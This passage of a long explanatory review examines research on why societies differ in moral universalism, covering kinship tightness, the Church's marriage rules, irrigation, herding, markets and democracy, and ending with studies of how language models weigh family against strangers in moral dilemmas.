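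To score present-day countries, Enke followed Giuliano and Nunn in matching the peoples of the Atlas to today's populations by language. Most Australians therefore get the kinship score of the English rather than that of the peoples who lived in Australia before colonisation. Language is an imperfect guide to ancestry, since most Jamaicans, for example, descend from enslaved Africans but speak English or an English-based creole, so this method probably traces them to England. The map shows loose ancestral kinship in Western Europe and the countries Western Europeans settled, intermediate values in South America, and wide variation in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa.

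### Trust, values, shame and punishment

Enke used the index to predict people's answers in several large surveys. He measured moral values with the moral foundations questionnaire. To compare shame with guilt, he used a study in which 2,921 students in 37 countries described times they had felt each emotion and rated how long and intense the feeling was. He also counted how often people searched Google for the two words, comparing only countries that share a language so that translation could not affect the result. For punishment, he used a survey that asked people in 76 countries how willing they were to punish someone who treats others unfairly and to take revenge for themselves.

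The table shows his estimates of the difference between the loosest and the tightest kinship systems, in standard deviations. The ranges reflect different sets of control variables, such as climate and continent.

| Outcome | Between countries | Between people living in the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Communal rather than universalist values | 1.09 to 1.20 | 0.33 to 0.35 (immigrants) |
| Trust in people in general | −0.60 to −1.04 | −0.16 to −0.22 (children of immigrants) |
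| Shame compared with guilt, students' reports | 1.28 to 1.66 | no test |
| Shame compared with guilt, Google searches | 1.03 to 1.43 | no test |
| Punishing for others compared with revenge | −1.26 to −1.35 | −0.10 to −0.29 (immigrants) |

All the estimates have the sign the theory predicts. Those in the last column are much smaller, but the two columns use different units. National averages vary much less than individuals do, so a standard deviation between countries is a smaller difference in trust or loyalty than a standard deviation between people. In the 60-country survey, the standard deviation of national averages was about 0.3 times that of individual scores. If the same ratio held for moral values, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations between countries would equal about 0.35 standard deviations between individuals, which matches the result for immigrants. In the punishment survey,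 the smaller immigrant estimates are hard to distinguish from zero, and only the estimate with the most controls is clearly significant.

The comparisons within countries are more convincing. Two women living in Sweden, one with Norwegian parents and one with Pakistani parents, face the same courts, schools and police. If they still differ in the way their parents' countries do, the difference cannot come from Swedish institutions, so their parents probably passed something on. These comparisons cannot show what that was, because parents pass on religion, attitudes to education and much else along with family customs.

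The measure closest to universalism is the gap between trust in in-groups and trust in out-groups, which is wider in countries with tighter ancestral kinship (a correlation of about 0.4 across 74 countries). Enke also compared 111 ethnic groups within 41 countries. The gap was about half a standard deviation wider among people whose ancestors had the tightest kinship than among those whose ancestors had the loosest, but the two groups hardly differed in whether they thought most people could be trusted. Kinship therefore seems to affect how sharply people distinguish insiders from outsiders more than how trusting they are overall.

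Experiments found the same pattern but cover few countries. Students from countries with tight ancestral kinship put less money into a shared pot with strangers (15 countries) and cheated the experimenter more in a game that rewarded lying (23 countries). Managers in such countries said that more management jobs went to relatives (114 countries). To check whether the index only reflected how organised the ancestors' governments were, Enke repeated his tests with a standard measure of political complexity from the Atlas, which predicted these outcomes only weakly.

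### The Church's marriage rules

Farming partly explains why kinship is looser in some places than in others. Farming peoples in the Atlas generally have tighter kinship than hunter-gatherers, though kinship is somewhat looser among those who farm most intensively. But Enke found that this pattern explains only about 10% of the variation, and it cannot explain why kinship is looser in Western Europe than in East Asia, where many peoples farmed at least as intensively. Schulz and his co-authors, who include Joseph Henrich, think the Church explains the difference. Henrich developed the argument at length in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020).

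According to Schulz and colleagues, most European peoples once had cousin marriage, polygyny (marriage to several wives) and clans or large bands of relatives, much like farming peoples elsewhere. From late antiquity onwards, the Western Church attacked these customs. It began by banning some marriages that maintained alliances between families, such as a widow's marriage to her dead husband's brother. In the early Middle Ages it extended the ban to distant cousins, in-laws, step-relatives and godparents, and soon after the year 1000 the ban covered sixth cousins. The Church also favoured marriage by choice over arranged marriage, and often required couples to set up their own homes. Because it also opposed adoption, remarriage and concubinage, many families had no legitimate heir and died out. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small, independent households, and people who could no longer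 rely on a clan had to learn to deal with strangers.

The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, adopted some of the same marriage rules, but it never banned cousin marriage so broadly and had little enthusiasm for enforcement. If the marriage rules were what mattered, long exposure to the Eastern Church should have had a weaker effect than long exposure to the Western Church.

Schulz and colleagues measured each country's exposure to the Western and Eastern Churches by counting the centuries it spent under each before 1500, adjusted for later migration. They did the same for 440 regions of Europe, using the spread of bishoprics. For kinship they used an equally weighted index of five customs from the Ethnographic Atlas, along with twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage. They examined 24 outcomes, including individualism, conformity, and trust and fairness towards strangers.

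Across countries, an extra 500 years under the Western Church was associated with a 91% lower rate of cousin marriage. Longer exposure also correlated at 0.63 with a combined scale of individualism and impersonal fairness. One outcome, which resembles the money splits, comes from a survey that asked people whether they would lie in court to protect a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian. People were less willing to lie in countries with longer exposure to the Western Church (a correlation of −0.69) and more willing where cousin marriage was common (0.63). Willingness to lie had a weaker correlation with the historical kinship index (0.26), which was not statistically significant. Diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage also left more New York parking tickets unpaid when immunity protected them from the fines (0.33).

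The results within Europe are harder to explain by differences in wealth or government, because Schulz and colleagues compare regions of the same country. They are also much smaller. People in regions with an extra thousand years of exposure to the Church were more trusting by about 0.12 of a standard deviation, which means a typical person there would be more trusting than about 55 out of 100 people in the less exposed region. The researchers call the effects large, given that all of Europe was Christian by 1500, but the difference is small for a thousand years of Church rule.

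Cousin marriage had a stronger relationship with behaviour in Italy, where the researchers could compare 92 provinces. In provinces with almost no cousin marriage, more than 60% of households used cheques, compared with fewer than 30% where it was most common. A doubling of the cousin marriage rate was associated with about eight fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28. The pattern remained after the researchers took account of the old borders of Naples and Sicily, so the contrast between north and south does not fully explain it.

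They also studied between about 13,000 and 15,000 adult children of immigrants in Europe. Each extra thousand years that the mother's country had spent under the Western Church was associated with differences of 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations in individualism, conformity, trust and expectations of fairness. In this sample, however, time under the Eastern Church was associated with differences at least as large in individualism, conformity and trust, although the estimate for trust was less certain. The theory does not predict this result, which suggests that part of what the researchers attribute to the Western Church's marriage rules may reflect something both branches of Christianity shared, or some other feature of the countries where they spread.

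Kinship may affect how people treat outsiders even if the Church had less to do with European kinship than Henrich believes. When Schulz and colleagues looked only at people whose mothers came from countries with little or no exposure to the Western Church, tighter kinship still predicted more conformity and less trust, with estimates that were similar in size but less precise. Kinship tightness also predicted differences between people whose families came from the same country but different ethnic groups.

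### What the money splits show

Most of these outcomes concern how people treat strangers in general, which is different from weighing a stranger against a relative. The money splits in the 60-country survey test the second directly. Cappelen and colleagues compared national universalism scores with three characteristics that bear on these theories:

| Characteristic of the country | Raw correlation with universalism | Correlation with national income held constant |
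|---|---|---|
| Tightness of ancestral kinship | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |

All three correlations have the expected sign, but the raw correlation with ancestral kinship is very weak. At −0.18, it accounts for about 3% of the variation between countries. Nigeria has tight ancestral kinship but ranks third-highest for universalism.

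The share of Christians has the strongest correlation, but it is poor evidence for the Church hypothesis because it measures how many people are Christian today, not how long their ancestors lived under the Western Church's marriage rules. Zambia and Zimbabwe rank second and fourth, yet missionaries brought Christianity to most of their people long after the Middle Ages. Ethiopia ranks first, but its ancient Church did not belong to the Western Church. France and Germany, the core of the Carolingian Empire, whose rulers helped the Church enforce the rules, rank twentieth and nineteenth from the bottom. Something else about Christian countries, perhaps Christian teaching about strangers, may explain the correlation, or it may arise largely because Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa have both many Christians and high scores for unrelated reasons.

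### Whether to hold income constant

Holding income constant strengthens the link with kinship, as it did with the trust gap, because income works against it. Countries with tight ancestral kinship tend to be poorer, and poorer countries are slightly more universalist, so their poverty goes with higher scores and hides part of the difference that goes with kinship. Enke found a correlation of −0.53 between kinship tightness and income in a larger set of countries. Putting this into the formula for a partial correlation, along with the raw −0.18 and the −0.24 between universalism and income, gives

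(−0.18 − (−0.53 × −0.24)) / √((1 − 0.53²)(1 − 0.24²)) ≈ −0.37.

This is close to the −0.42 that Cappelen and colleagues report. The remaining difference is probably due to the different sets of countries.

It is much less clear that researchers *should* hold income constant. If countries are rich or poor for reasons unrelated to kinship, such as oil, removing the effect of income gives a cleaner estimate of kinship's effect. But many supporters of the kinship theory believe that tight kinship itself held back economic growth by making people reluctant to trade with strangers. In that case income is a consequence of kinship, and holding it constant removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Enke therefore calls income a "bad control", though most of his own results hold when he controls for it. On this view the right figure for the money splits is the raw −0.18, and the overall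 link between kinship and universalism is weak.

Controlling for income could even create a link between kinship and universalism where none exists. Suppose that kinship has no effect on universalism, that tight kinship makes countries poor, and that colonial conquest makes countries both poorer and more universalist. Poor countries with loose kinship would then mostly be poor because of conquest, and so would be more universalist. Poor countries with tight kinship could be poor without having been conquered, so they would be less universalist on average. A researcher who compared only equally poor countries would find that tight kinship goes with less universalism.

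Nobody knows which of these explanations is closest to the truth. The raw correlation is the better guide to whether people in tight-kinship countries are less universalist, and it suggests they are, but only slightly. The partial correlation supports the claim that kinship has an effect of its own, but only if income is not a result of kinship or of something else that also shapes universalism. The link with cousin marriage is the more robust of the two kinship results because it is significant in both the raw and partial correlations.

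### Objections and replies

One objection is that the Ethnographic Atlas gives each people a single code for each custom, however much villages or social classes differed. It also lacks information on cousin marriage for 253 peoples. Enke inferred the missing information from words for relatives, since languages often have separate words for cousins one may marry and cousins one may not. He points out that Murdock compiled the work of many ethnographers, so Murdock's own opinions are unlikely to have shaped the data much.

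Systematic mistakes in the Atlas are more troubling than random ones, which would weaken correlations rather than create them. For example, anthropologists interested in African clans may have recorded more clans there than they would have elsewhere. But in the money splits this would work against the theory, because sub-Saharan Africans are among the most universalist people in the survey. If the Atlas exaggerates how tight their kinship was, the true link between tight kinship and low universalism is stronger than it looks.

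A more serious objection is that neighbouring countries are not independent observations. Norway and Sweden share a religion and much of their history, and they speak closely related languages, so finding loose kinship and high trust in both adds little to finding them in one. With 60 independent countries, a correlation at least as strong as −0.42 with income held constant would arise by chance about one time in 1,000. If shared history leaves only about 20 independent cases, it would arise about one time in 14.

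Schulz and colleagues addressed this problem by using statistical tests that allow for resemblance between nearby or culturally related countries, and by comparing countries on the same continent. Most of their results held up. Enke also compared countries on the same continent and found similar results. The money splits are the most direct measure of universalism, but they have had no such test, and Cappelen and colleagues held only income constant in these correlations. Studies of immigrants also have this problem to some extent, because thousands of people from a few dozen related countries still provide only a few dozen partly independent histories.

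Historians have raised doubts about the Church's motives. An article quoted on the blog New Savanna (2019) calls the reasons for the bans "somewhat unclear", though Church fathers such as Augustine condemned incest. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in 1983 that the Church gained land when families died out without heirs. The rules could have broken up clans whatever the clergy hoped to achieve, but their motives would matter to the theory if the Church had been strictest in places where family ties were already loose.

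Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the existence of a bishopric does not show how well the Church enforced its marriage rules. According to the same article, priests and elders checked family trees before weddings. But in 1215 the Church reduced the ban from sixth cousins to third cousins, and it often let people marry a cousin if they asked for permission. Schulz and colleagues use requests for such permission to estimate twentieth-century cousin marriage in Italy, Spain and France. To address the enforcement problem, they repeated their regional analysis using membership of the Carolingian Empire in 814 instead of years of exposure, because the empire's rulers had worked with the Church to enforce the rules. The results were similar.

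It is also uncertain how tight European kinship was before the Church's bans. Schulz told the Harvard Gazette (*Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties*, 2019) that there is good evidence it was not much different from kinship in the rest of the world. But the historians Brent Shaw and Richard Saller argued in 1984 that marriage between close relatives was rare in the western Roman Empire even before it became Christian. If they are right, the Church can't have abolished a widespread custom there, and looser families may have made its rules easier to accept. The regional data cannot settle this, because nobody has records of cousin marriage across Europe from before the bans.

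Causation could also run the other way, from values to kinship. People who already cared about outsiders may have been happier to marry them and to leave their parents' household. Because the customs were recorded around 1900, today's attitudes can't have shaped them, but older attitudes could have shaped both the customs and today's attitudes. Enke makes no causal claim and accepts that morality may feed back into family structure. Schulz and colleagues go further, though they concede that causation is hard to prove without a natural experiment. They controlled for Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, and population density in the year 500, in case the Church had spread first to places that were already prosperous. Exposure to the Church within Europe still predicted the outcomes, but they could not control for attitudes that nobody recorded at the time.

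For kinship, Cappelen and colleagues report only correlations between countries, but the 60-country survey could support a better test. It includes 2,741 first-generation migrants, whose data they used to study the effects of democracy. The same data could be used to test whether migrants from tight-kinship countries give more to their families than other migrants living in the same place do.

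## Farming, markets and democracy as explanations

People's livelihoods can depend on others besides their relatives. Rice farmers need neighbours who will share water, herders need companions who will defend the animals far from home, and merchants have to deal with people they may never meet again. Economists and psychologists have used each of these ties to explain why some societies are more universalist than others. Other researchers argue that people who choose their rulers together come to treat one another alike.

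### Irrigation and rice

A household can grow rain-fed wheat with little outside help. Paddy rice depends on channels that the whole village has to dig and clear, and a family may lose its crop if those upstream take too much water. Rice also needs far more labour than wheat, much of it in the few days of planting out and harvest, so families take turns working in each other's fields. A rice farmer who falls out with his neighbours risks losing both water and help. Supporters of this theory think such villages taught people to put the local group first, and that their descendants kept the habit after most of them had stopped farming.

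Thomas Talhelm and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 within China, where farmers have long grown wheat in the north and rice in the south. Han Chinese students from the rice provinces thought of themselves less as separate individuals than students from the wheat provinces did, and they showed more favouritism towards friends in an imagined business deal. The students all lived under the same government, but north and south also differ in climate, wealth and centuries of history. In 2024 Talhelm and Xiawei Dong published a better-controlled comparison. After the communists took power, the government had assigned people more or less at random to two similar state farms in Ningxia, one growing rice and the other wheat. The rice farmers favoured friends over strangers more strongly than the wheat farmers did. Climate and ancient history can't explain that difference, but with only two farms,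 something else that differed between them could.

To compare countries, the economist Johannes Buggle used the Ethnographic Atlas to estimate how much each population's ancestors relied on irrigation. Cappelen and colleagues found that universalism is lower where ancestors relied on irrigation more. The raw correlation is −0.33, and it is −0.38 with national income held constant. By the formula for partial correlations, these figures imply that irrigation and income are only weakly correlated, at about −0.15. Whether to control for income, a disputed choice that matters a lot for kinship tightness, therefore makes little difference here.

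A correlation of −0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation between countries, and there are exceptions. Farmers in the Andes irrigated their land long before the Spanish conquest, yet Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador are among the 16 most universalist countries in the survey. So is the Philippines, where people have grown wet rice for centuries. Heavy irrigation is concentrated in Asia and North Africa and rare south of the Sahara, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between these regions.

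The survey gives little support to the specific mechanism either. If shared water tied people to their neighbours in particular, neighbours should rank unusually high in irrigated countries. But Cappelen and colleagues found that countries rank the in-groups in much the same order. People favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. Irrigation may have strengthened loyalty to one's own people in general, but that is a less specific claim.

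### Moving herds between pastures

Transhumant pastoralists move their animals between seasonal pastures. Animals are easy to steal, and herders on the move are often beyond the reach of any court, so they need companions they can trust completely. Many also lend part of the herd to trusted relatives so that one outbreak of disease doesn't ruin them.

*In-Group – Out-Group Trust* (Le Rossignol and Lowes, 2025) tests whether this history still affects whom people trust. It scores each people in the Ethnographic Atlas by the share of its food that came from herding, but gives a 0 to any people with permanent settlements. A people that got 60% of its food from camels and lived in camps scores 0.6, but would score 0 if it lived in permanent villages.

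Across 104 countries, a one standard deviation increase in ancestral herding is associated with a 0.16 to 0.34 standard deviation increase in the gap between trust in in-groups and trust in out-groups. Iraq, which scores 0.8 for herding, has one of the widest trust gaps. Le Rossignol and Lowes estimate that without its herding history, Iraq's gap would be about as wide as the Czech Republic's. When they compare only countries on the same continent, the association is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. Within countries, the trust gap differed by about 0.23 to 0.33 points between an ethnic group with no herding ancestry and one whose ancestors lived entirely by herding, against an average gap of 1.1.

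Le Rossignol and Lowes have changed their explanation for the pattern. In *Ancestral Livelihoods and Moral Universalism* (2022), they reported that the effect was strongest where herders dealt with groups that made their living in other ways. In the 2025 version, they argue that herders and farmers were mostly on friendly terms, since herders supplied manure and farmers let the animals graze on stubble after the harvest. They now think that distrust came from competition with other herders for grass and water. To support this, they mapped 2,013 historical migration routes and found that the link with distrust is stronger along flat routes, which cross more ethnic boundaries. The new account has better evidence, but the change suggests that the correlation alone is consistent with more than one explanation.

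The 60-country survey has not been used to test the effect of herding, and Iraq gives reason not to assume that the result would carry over. Iraqis trust insiders far more than outsiders, but they divide money slightly more evenly than Americans do. Herding may have made people wary of strangers without making them think that strangers deserve less.

### How trade could shape what parents teach

Most explanations of this kind leave out how an economic tie in one century becomes a moral conviction in the next. *The Scope of Cooperation* (Tabellini, 2008) proposes a mechanism in which parents consider the people their children will deal with when choosing what to teach them.

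In his model, people live at different distances from one another. Distance may be geographical, but it can also stand for differences in religion, class or ethnicity. Two people meet once and each decides whether to cheat. Cheating a partner who is honest brings a gain of *w*. Honesty brings a feeling of satisfaction worth *d* with someone at no distance, and the feeling fades at a rate θ as the distance *y* grows, so that it is worth d × e^(−θy). In the simplest case, where being cheated costs as much as cheating gains, a person is honest as long as this satisfaction exceeds *w*. That holds up to a distance of

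Y = ln(d / w) / θ.

Suppose that honesty is worth 10 at distance 0 and cheating gains 5. Carlo's conscience fades quickly with distance, with a θ of 0.5, so he is honest up to a distance of 1.4. Rosa's fades more slowly, with a θ of 0.1, so she is honest up to 6.9. Both are honest with a cousin at distance 1 and cheat a foreign trader at distance 10, but only Rosa is honest with a merchant from the next town at distance 4.

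Parents can make an effort to raise a child like Rosa. An honest child earns less, but parents judge the child's life by their own values, and parents who share Rosa's values take satisfaction in the child's honesty. The effort is worthwhile only if the child will often deal with people at distances between 1.4 and 6.9, because at other distances a child like Rosa behaves the same way as a child like Carlo. If everyone trades with cousins, parents have little reason to teach honesty towards strangers. They have more reason when trade reaches the next town, but less again if their children deal mainly with people so remote that not even Rosa would be honest with them.

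Values then change slowly, because only parents like Rosa make the effort. If *n* is the share of people like her, δ the share of children who turn out that way without any teaching, and *f* the extra chance that her teaching adds, the share in the next generation is

δ + f × n.

With δ at 0.2 and *f* at 0.5, the share settles at 40%. If trade with the next town collapses and *f* falls to 0.2, the share drops to 28% in the next generation, then 25.6%, and eventually 25%. For a few generations, people remain more universalist than the new level of trade would sustain.

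Courts that punish cheating between distant traders also extend the range over which Rosa is honest, so teaching children to be like her makes more difference. Better enforcement inside a small community makes that teaching matter less, because Carlo then behaves well towards more of the people he meets. Tabellini's example of local enforcement is the Sicilian mafia, which protected its clients and made people who refused its services easy to abuse.

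This model is theoretical, and it is hard to refute. More trade can widen or narrow people's concern, depending on where their partners fall relative to the two limits, which nobody can observe. Tabellini cites research on Indonesia, where districts that lost many migrants to nearby industrial areas also lost trust and community ties. That fits the model, but so would a finding that trade had made the migrants more honest with strangers.

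### Experiments on market exposure

In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues published the best-known test of whether markets make people fairer. They ran games in 15 populations, from Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to people in rural Missouri. In the simplest game, one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous member of the same community and can keep it all. The researchers measured exposure to markets as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than hunted, gathered or grew. People in populations that bought more of their food made more equal offers.

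Market exposure went with more generous treatment of anonymous people, but players were choosing between themselves and someone else, not between a relative and a stranger. Populations that buy their food also tend to have roads, schools and missionaries, and Henrich and colleagues found that belonging to a world religion went with fairer offers in some of the games.

Greenland offers a better comparison, because people in the same village may live by different means. Some work for wages or sell what they catch, while their neighbours still depend heavily on hunting, fishing and sharing. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, studied 543 people in 13 villages to compare people within the same village. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes the method in an account quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne (*Apropos Grønland…*, 2022). Players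 rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. In some rounds a lower report benefited someone else, either a member of the player's own group or an outsider. Nobody could tell whether an individual player had lied, but too many high numbers in a group would suggest that some of its members had.

People who took part in the market economy cheated less. According to a summary by Lund University, they also discriminated less between their own community and outsiders. This measure is closer to universalism than Henrich's because it compares how the same people treat insiders and outsiders. Comparing people within villages also removes differences in climate, local government and remoteness, but it can't show that markets changed how anyone behaved. Greenlanders who are already comfortable with strangers may be more likely to take jobs in shops, and those who feel bound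 to their relatives may prefer to hunt with them.

Trading can also have undesirable effects in the short run. In an experiment Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013, 46% of people who decided alone accepted €10 to let a mouse die, compared with 76% in a market with many traders. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later found that repeating a decision, rather than trading as such, weakened people's morals. These short laboratory experiments provide little evidence about how a lifetime of buying and selling affects people.

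### Industry and the campaign against slavery

Britain's campaign against slavery, which asked people to act on behalf of strangers thousands of miles away, grew during the Industrial Revolution. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, studied whether the two were connected. They collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. They had no yearly figures for local industry, so they estimated its growth from local coal deposits and old water mills. The number of petitions grew about 19% more over the period in parishes with the most coal than in parishes with none.

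Individual factory owners were also more likely to support abolition. Members of Parliament with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to side with the antislavery party at least once in the votes of 1833. The gap fell to 27 points after the researchers controlled for party, religion, education and constituency. But only 25 of the 546 members had such interests.

Figueroa and Fouka argue that industry gave money and influence to people who already had universalist values and had little to lose, since only one of the 25 had links to slave ownership. They do not conclude that commerce made people more universalist. Members with commercial interests are a difficult case for the idea that trade widens concern. They dealt with distant people for a living, yet about 30% of them had links to slavery, and their speeches were no more universalist than anyone else's.

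The evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on votes. The researchers counted words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary in parliamentary speeches and found that industrialists used more universalist language. But when they compared speeches within the same debate, the estimate fell by about half and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The words behind the result are also odd. The dictionary counts "war", "attack" and "destroy" as universalist, and industrialists used these unusually often but used "justice" and "injustice" unusually rarely.

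Religion mattered at least as much as industry at the start of the antislavery movement. Among prominent men, being a Quaker was the strongest predictor of joining the antislavery society founded in 1787, followed by having industrial interests. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, one speaker traces antislavery feeling to Enlightenment ideas, Christian faith, and people who wanted to support or attack the British Empire. Industrial wealth may have helped such a coalition win without creating its members' convictions.

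### Growing up under democracy

If Rawls was right that fair institutions create obligations between compatriots, democracy might make people treat their compatriots more alike, since every vote counts the same. Cappelen and colleagues used a standard index that scores each country's democracy from 0 to 10, based on how openly people compete for power and how far institutions limit their leaders. The index's correlation with universalism is only 0.22 (p = 0.09), but rises to 0.42 when income is held constant. India and Israel have held competitive elections for most of their modern history, yet both are in the bottom three for universalism.

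Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to prove much, so the researchers compared people within countries, starting with people of different ages. A Spaniard of 80 spent her first 35 years under Franco, while her grandson has known only democracy. In Venezuela, older people remember decades of competitive elections, while young people have grown up as democracy declined. If democracy widens people's moral concern, the usual tendency of young people to be more universalist should be stronger in Spain and weaker in Venezuela. Comparing age gaps across countries controls for the effects of age itself and for anything about a country that affects all its generations equally.

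Each additional point in a person's lifetime average democracy score was associated with a 0.38-point rise in universalism. The Spanish grandmother and her grandson differ by roughly five points on democracy, which implies a gap of about 1.9 points in universalism, the same as the average gap between the older and younger halves of a country. A full ten-point difference in democracy would imply a gap of 3.8 points, less than a fifth of the distance between China and Ethiopia.

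The other comparison uses 2,741 migrants. Like the immigrant studies of kinship, it compares migrants living in the same country, some from democracies and others from dictatorships. The table gives the estimated change in each score for one extra point of democracy, with standard errors in brackets. All the estimates control for national income and for people's sex, income, education and city life, and those for migrants also control for climate and malaria in the country of origin.

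| Score | Age groups: lifetime democracy in own country | Migrants: democracy in country of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Composite universalism | 0.34 (0.10) | 0.27 (0.15) |
| Domestic universalism | 0.41 (0.11) | 0.46 (0.15) |
| Foreign universalism | 0.21 (0.13) | 0.06 (0.20) |

Both comparisons suggest that democracy has a clearer effect on how people treat strangers at home than on how they treat foreigners, as Rawls would have expected. This difference does not fit the regional pattern so well, because Western Europe has long been democratic but is more even-handed between compatriots and foreigners than between its own groups.

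The age result depends on a disputed correction, in which Cappelen and colleagues reversed some respondents' answers. Without it, the estimate was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to extreme scores, and recording an answer of 0 as 100 would indeed hide a small effect. But the respondents whose answers they reversed were a little older than average, and a correction that lowers older people's scores more often than younger people's can alter the age gaps the test relies on. They also had not planned this analysis in advance.

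The migrant estimates have other weaknesses. Migrants are not typical of the countries they leave, and people who flee a dictatorship may dislike what it taught them. The survey did not record when they moved, so some may have left as infants. Cappelen and colleagues also did not control for kinship or religion in the country of origin, so part of the apparent effect of democracy could come from families.

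### Rival explanations and links in a chain

Some of these explanations could be true at once. The kinship, irrigation and herding explanations are versions of one idea, that people come to care most about those they depend on, and in practice they overlap. Rice-growing southern China also had the country's strongest clans, and the anthropologist Maurice Freedman suggested that irrigation had helped them grow. If he was right, irrigation affected people's morals partly through kinship, and a researcher who holds kinship constant will understate irrigation's effect.

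Irrigation may have reduced universalism by helping to keep autocrats in power, as well as by binding villagers together. In 2017 Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender found that countries where irrigation greatly improves harvests are less likely to be democratic, which they attribute to elites who controlled the water and the best land. Moral values can also shape political institutions. In Tabellini's model, voters with narrow loyalties choose weak courts, which then give their children little reason to be honest with strangers.

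The explanations do conflict over wealth. The 16 highest-scoring countries in the survey all have low or middle incomes, and 13 of them are in sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. If markets widen concern, the most universalist people should instead be in rich countries, where people buy nearly all their food and work with strangers. But ten of the 11 lowest-scoring countries also have low or middle incomes. Because low- and middle-income countries are at both extremes and rich ones are mostly in between, income does little to explain why Zambia and Pakistan score so differently.

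Defenders of the market theory can reply that poverty does not keep people out of markets. A trader in Kumasi, Ghana, may deal with more strangers in a week than an office worker in Oslo. This is plausible, but Lahore has crowded markets too. In Tabellini's model, universalism can fall again once trade becomes very distant. This could explain why rich countries no longer lead, but not why poor countries differ so much from one another.

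Democracy works better as an explanation in Latin America than in Africa. Ethiopia has spent almost all of its modern history under an emperor, a military junta or a single dominant party, and Zimbabwe, which ranks fourth, has had one ruling party since 1980. Irrigation fits the contrast between Africa and Asia best, because most African farmers have relied on rain. But Kenya and Tanzania score high and Uganda very low, although they are neighbours with mostly rain-fed farming, low incomes and a history of British rule. Either something else shaped their morals or the survey mismeasured at least one of the three countries.

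## How language models choose between family and strangers

Kinship, irrigation and elections cannot shape a language model directly, but developers train it on text by people who live with them, and then train it further to act as an assistant. Researchers have begun to ask models the kinds of questions that psychologists ask people about family and strangers. Almost all the models below date from 2023 to 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the findings may not hold for newer models.

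### Reporting a friend or a relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2026) tested six models on a modern version of Confucius's case of the father who stole a sheep. Each prompt described someone who witnessed an assault, a fraud or a burglary. Each crime had four levels of severity. The fraud, for example, ranged from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000 with fake receipts. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative of the witness.

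For each of the 16 combinations of severity and closeness, the researchers wrote 27 variants, using three crimes, three scenarios for each crime and three ways of describing the culprit. They paired each of these 432 cases with three questions, making 1,296 prompts. The questions were whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B. Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

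Under all three questions, the models said yes more often when the crime was worse and less often when the culprit was closer, but the size of these effects depended heavily on the question. When asked whether reporting is right, every model had a median yes rate above 90% across the 16 combinations, so closeness made little difference. When asked whether people report, the models said yes about half the time on average, and the rate dropped sharply as the culprit became closer. When asked whether they themselves would report, they said yes more than 90% of the time on average.

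The reasons also changed with the question. In one case, a best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. Asked whether it is right to report him, o3-mini answered yes, because a personal relationship shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. Asked whether people report him, it answered no, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend may hold them back. The model used loyalty to predict what people do but gave it almost no weight in judging what is right. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in all six models, which represent communal morality but don't act on it.

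The researchers asked the models only whether people protect a brother, but a communal moralist also thinks it is right to do so. A model that predicts silence may therefore be representing loyalty as a common weakness rather than as the right thing to do. Asking the models whether most people would approve of reporting a brother would have distinguished these possibilities.

Language models say they would act more morally than they predict others would, and people show a similar gap. People's own choices in the 60-country survey also nearly matched what they thought was right, and in 2000 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported that students expected to be more generous than their fellow students.

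It is unclear how accurate the models' predictions are, because nobody compared them with what witnesses do. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions ranked those cases in nearly the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.94). But the annotators judged whether someone *should* report each case, which is closer to the question about what is right.

The result may also be less general than the agreement among six models suggests. Kim and colleagues ran the same prompts on four versions of OLMo, an open family of models. One version predicted that people report 75% of the time but rated reporting as right only 58% of the time, the reverse of the usual gap. Two others predicted that people report only 11% and 13% of the time. They chose to report 53% and 61% of the time themselves, well below the 84% and 77% of the time they rated reporting as right.

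### Breaking a rule for one's family

Refusing to cover for a brother may show equal concern for everyone or only respect for the law. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the person in need instead of the culprit. They used existing dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages from a gang is to kill the gang's leader. In the relational version, the hostages are "your family". Two other versions kept the hostages anonymous and either spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do or vividly described the victims' suffering. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and the researchers checked them. A relational version made sense for 178 of the dilemmas.

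The study put the dilemmas to 22 models in November 2025, from Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each model answered every version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three phrasings and two orders of the options. The shift is how much more often a model chooses to kill the leader when the hostages are family than when they are strangers, and it would be zero for a full universalist. If a model makes that choice in 12 of 60 answers for strangers and 15 of 60 for family, its rate rises from 20% to 25%, a shift of 5 percentage points.

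The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma. The table gives the average shift towards breaking the rule, in percentage points.

| Who answered | Benefits spelled out | Suffering described | Family instead of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
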